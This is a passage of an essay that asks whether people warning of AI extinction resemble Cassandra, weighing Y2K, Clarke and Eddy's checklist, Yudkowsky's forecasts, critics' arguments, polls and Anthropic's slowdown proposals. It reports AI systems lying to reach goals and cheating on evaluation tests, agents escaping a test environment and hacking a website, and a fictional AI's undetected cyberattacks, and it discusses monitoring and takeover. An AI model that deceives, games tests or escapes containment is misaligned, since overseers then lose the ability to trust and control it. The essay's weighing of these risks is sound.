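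The test failures are the strongest evidence in this dispute, because engineers could set a system's clock to the last seconds of 1999 and watch what happened. They show that the fault was real and serious, but not that civilisation was in danger or that the repairs had to cost $100 billion. Bemer's sober warning was true and the later predictions of mass death probably were not, but people generally lump the two together when they remember Y2K.

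A warning can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if no disaster follows. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated people living near the volcano La Soufrière, and the feared eruption never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers nevertheless judged the evacuation justified. The Cassandra image cannot represent such a case, because the only thing that counts in her favour is that the disaster came.

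The problem is worst with extinction. Keynes had hindsight, but nobody will be able to look back on human extinction and admit that the warners were right. Survival would not settle the argument neatly either, because a warner could always say that the danger still lay ahead or that precautions had worked. Critics reasonably complain that such a forecast can be put off for ever. Both sides therefore have to rely on evidence other than the disaster itself. That evidence was good for Y2K because engineers could rehearse the event, but nobody can safely rehearse losing control of a superintelligence.

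### If nobody will listen, why warn?

Finally, the name suggests that warning is futile. This is harmless in a tragedy but a poor message for a campaign. Anyone who asks governments to act must think they might listen, and a true Cassandra has no hope of that. A listener who accepts the whole comparison could conclude that the disaster is coming and that writing to a politician is pointless.

Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for *The Atlantic*, reported that extinction warners were tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". He quoted Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, as saying "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technological safeguards in place, because the industry was moving too fast. But by Wong's own account, Soares still thought it worth raising the alarm. Soares was pessimistic but not fatalistic, since he had given up on making the technology safe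 in time but was still pressing to stop its development.

Someone giving a warning can also use the name to dare the audience to prove it wrong, as Charles Leslie did with *Cassandra. (But I hope not)*. That works only if the audience also hears the "But I hope not," which the name on its own usually doesn't suggest.

A more practical reason to resist the comparison is that Apollo's curse was permanent, whereas audiences change. Institutions that dismissed warnings about AI in the 2010s did so when AI systems could do very little, and the case became easier to make as the systems improved. Someone who concludes from those dismissals that the authorities will never care is making what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, which means blaming character for behaviour that had more to do with circumstances. An argument that failed ten years ago may succeed with a different official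 today, even if the warner repeats it word for word.

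## Testing the comparison: are the warnings accurate, and are they ignored?

Clarke and Eddy wanted officials to be able to recognise a Cassandra before the disaster, so *Warnings* includes a checklist they call the Cassandra Coefficient. It is the closest thing to a ready-made test of whether someone who warns of extinction is a Cassandra.

### The Cassandra Coefficient

Clarke and Eddy's checklist has 24 factors in four groups: the warning, the decision makers who would have to act on it, the person giving it, and the critics. The user scores each group high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017). No formula turns the factors into a score. Garber (2017) notes in the review *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that Clarke and Eddy rely on the analyst's subjective judgement.

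People may dismiss a warning because it sounds outlandish, or because of "initial occurrence syndrome", the difficulty of taking seriously something that has never happened before. Clarke says in a Big Think video that people giggle when he asks them about an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have seen a film about it.

Decision makers may fail to act on a warning because nobody clearly has the job of acting ("diffusion of responsibility") or because they can't follow the evidence ("complexity mismatch"). Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts showing that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Clarke says Markopolos was talking to lawyers, who didn't understand his evidence.

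Clarke gives most weight to the warner. To Clarke, a Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. In a talk reported by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, he added that Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong. They also tend to be off-putting, because being ignored makes them strident.

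The main question about critics is whether they dispute the data or reject the warning without considering it. Some have money at stake, like the experts whom tobacco companies paid to defend smoking. Others show "scientific reticence", which means they are unwilling to draw a conclusion until the evidence is complete. The climate scientist James Hansen told Clarke and Eddy that meeting that standard would require melting Greenland repeatedly.

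Clarke says the checklist can help tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little", the bird in the fable who thinks the sky is falling. But many of the factors only explain why people ignore a warning. Whether a regulator can follow the mathematics, for example, doesn't affect whether it is correct. A high score could therefore mean that a warner is probably right, or only that people would probably ignore her if she were right.

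Clarke explains in another Big Think video that the book examines seven people he regards as known Cassandras and seven possible ones. Yudkowsky is one of the possible ones, and the four groups give mixed results for him. The disaster he predicts has no precedent and sounds like science fiction, and no single official is responsible for preventing it. He clearly feels a duty to warn. But in 2017 he was a self-taught theorist with little data, unlike Clarke's recognised expert, who runs the programme that collects the numbers. Clarke and Eddy left the question open in their article that year. Eddy has since endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing "This is our warning", but added that he will keep betting on humanity.

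A professional investor who reviewed *Warnings* in 2018 tried the checklist on the Madoff case. The warning scored low, the decision makers moderate, Markopolos high and his critics low. The reviewer would therefore have given the warning a fairly low priority, although it was true and is one of the book's own examples. The reviewer then tried several other warnings, including ones about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, a shortage of internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water), and got "maybe" each time. Another user might have scored them differently, and two officials could likewise disagree about AI after filling in the same form.

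One problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their factors from seven famous disasters that someone had correctly warned about. Those cases can't show whether a trait identifies true warners, because that also depends on how common the trait is among false ones. In the earlier worked example, the odds that a warning was true were 1 to 11. A trait equally common among true and false warners would leave those odds unchanged. To make a warning as likely to be true as false, the trait would have to be 11 times as common among true warners.

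An off-putting personality probably fails this test, because cranks are also strident and ignored. Expertise and openness to refutation are more promising but may not be enough. The investor pointed out that thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and saw too little difference between the warnings that came true and those that did not.

### What accuracy can mean before the event

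People who warn of extinction also differ in the odds they give. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. If the true figure is a little over 10%, humanity will most likely survive the decade, and Hubinger will still have been right to warn. Cassandra never gave odds, but a warning like Hubinger's is accurate if its odds are about right, and a single outcome can't show whether they were.

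Predictions about the years before a disaster are easier to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought in 2008 that such worries were comically premature, gives Yudkowsky a good deal of credit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book. By 2025, AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on the tests meant to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned they might. AI companies were racing one another and abandoning promises about safety, as he had also foreseen. Aaronson concludes that anyone who follows the evidence should move towards Yudkowsky's view, though he remains much less confident of doom himself.

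Failed predictions are harder to count. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the same book, faults Yudkowsky and Soares for not changing their minds when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky has long worried about AI improving itself so fast that nobody could correct it. So far, self-improvement has been gradual, with companies using AI for years to write code and speed up their chips. That is some evidence against a sudden leap, but one could still come.

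Aaronson grants that Yudkowsky got things wrong about AI, but compares dwelling on those errors to nitpicking what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s. The comparison assumes too much, because Churchill's errors look small in light of the war that followed, and the main event in Yudkowsky's forecast has not happened. Yudkowsky also rarely gives dates, so few of his forecasts can be scored. His record is good evidence that he understood some of the problems early, but weaker evidence for a figure as high as 99.5%.

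The most detailed material to check is the book's story about an AI called Sable. When its training ends, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the public knew that AI had done it. The story was more accurate about the mathematics than about how people would react, but Yudkowsky and Soares offered it as an illustration, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast.

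### The steps that remain unsettled

Readers can also judge the warning by the argument for it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds the argument intriguing but unproven.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, whose faults may show only after it is out of reach. They also compare training an AI to natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction but left humans craving ice cream. Kraus answers that engineers can stop training, test the system and change it, which evolution could not. Developers might also use weaker AIs to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust with it. Hubinger, who works on alignment, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was not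 clearly on track to have one. That supports the pessimists' view of the current state of the work, but doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

Some critics question whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security could stop an AI from stealing a copy of itself, other AIs could monitor its messages, and inventing new weapons might take slow experiments however fast it could think. Aaronson also suspects there would be practical bottlenecks, especially where the story relies on self-replicating nanotechnology. Killing everyone would be much harder than causing a catastrophe, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen anyone from the doomers' world explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to harm people to annihilating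 the whole species.

The third question is what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Accidents might alarm governments into acting, and researchers might carry safety methods from each generation of AI to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail when AI first becomes strong enough to kill everyone, since nobody can safely test them on AI that strong beforehand. Kraus does not see why there should be such a sharp divide between that AI and the weaker AI before it.

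For the disaster to happen, all three answers have to go the wrong way. Suppose that the chance of each going wrong, given that the earlier ones have, is one in two. The chance of disaster is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or about one in eight, close to Hubinger's figure. If each chance were 80%, the result would be 51%. To reach 99.5%, each would have to average about 99.8%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how someone who is merely unsure about every step can arrive at an alarming risk, and how much more certainty Yudkowsky needs. Kraus calls the 99.5% premature and thinks it is just as premature for sceptics to declare victory.

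### Heard and partly believed

Whether the warnings are ignored depends on whether "ignored" means unheard, disbelieved or not acted on. They are clearly being heard now. Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in his resignation post of 8 September 2026 that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. The post reached far beyond the industry. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon gave a round of interviews and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

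Well-known researchers backed him. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His support is the most significant because he had been one of the more hopeful people in the field. By Clarke's standards, the people giving these warnings have far better credentials than Yudkowsky had in 2017.

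The public is worried too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

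However, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be "somewhat concerned" about it, so concern doesn't necessarily mean belief. When Quinnipiac pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) attributes the public's disbelief to the warners' manner. At a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, Wennerberg asked why the extinction warners and the people protesting against data centres had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. He thinks Hubinger announced the possible death of everyone as though it were a fun fact. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, said there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or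 collateral damage. Wennerberg complains that such claims come with dry qualifications. Most people who believed them would be frantic, so a calm tone makes listeners doubt that the speaker means it.

One audience's laughter is weaker evidence than a national poll, but Wennerberg may have noticed something the polls don't measure. People can tell a pollster they are concerned and still find it hard to take the warners quite seriously. If he is right, the warners have almost the opposite problem from Aeschylus's Cassandra, who wails and raves before the palace.

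Others have listened to the warnings and object to their content, so they disbelieve the warnings rather than ignore them. Forlini complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and offered no documents showing how companies had disregarded the danger. Marcus defended Coxon against personal smears and thought him well placed to describe what people in the companies believe, but not an authority on how the world works outside them.

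### The charge of marketing

Some people also doubt the warnings because AI companies may profit from them. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes much the same charge as Jones did with "criti-hype", but thinks a sincere warning can still advertise the product, since an AI able to wipe out civilisation would surely be able to handle work emails.

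It is plausible that the warnings benefit the companies, as the charge suggests. Marcus makes a similar charge, saying that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever doomers raise the alarm. But this is a less convincing explanation of why people give the warnings. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of acting irresponsibly. A motive for making a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. Still, Clarke and Eddy tell readers to be wary of critics with money at stake, and the same rule should apply to people who give warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

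### Heeded, but not by much

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

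Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve its successors, and government powers to block dangerous models.

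Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to run from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and guard the model against theft. No incident had prompted it. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

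*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research carries on. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It expects a longer delay if companies wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has agreed to wait 14 days as an experiment, and if it kept this up, the group expects the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. These results are uncertain and come from a model built by people who favour a pause, but they suggest that the action taken so far is small compared with the danger the warners describe.

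Governments have done little more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and Amodei says that a White House accord has encouraged companies to admit independent evaluators. But by early December Congress had enacted none of his five proposals, though 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow development, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

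Amodei fits the image of Cassandra poorly because he can act on his own warning. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that outside monitors can restrain a company without penalties like those that banking regulators can impose. In his defence, Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a careful company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Yudkowsky and Soares already believe that superintelligence cannot be built safely with anything like today's methods, so slowing the race would not count as heeding their warning.
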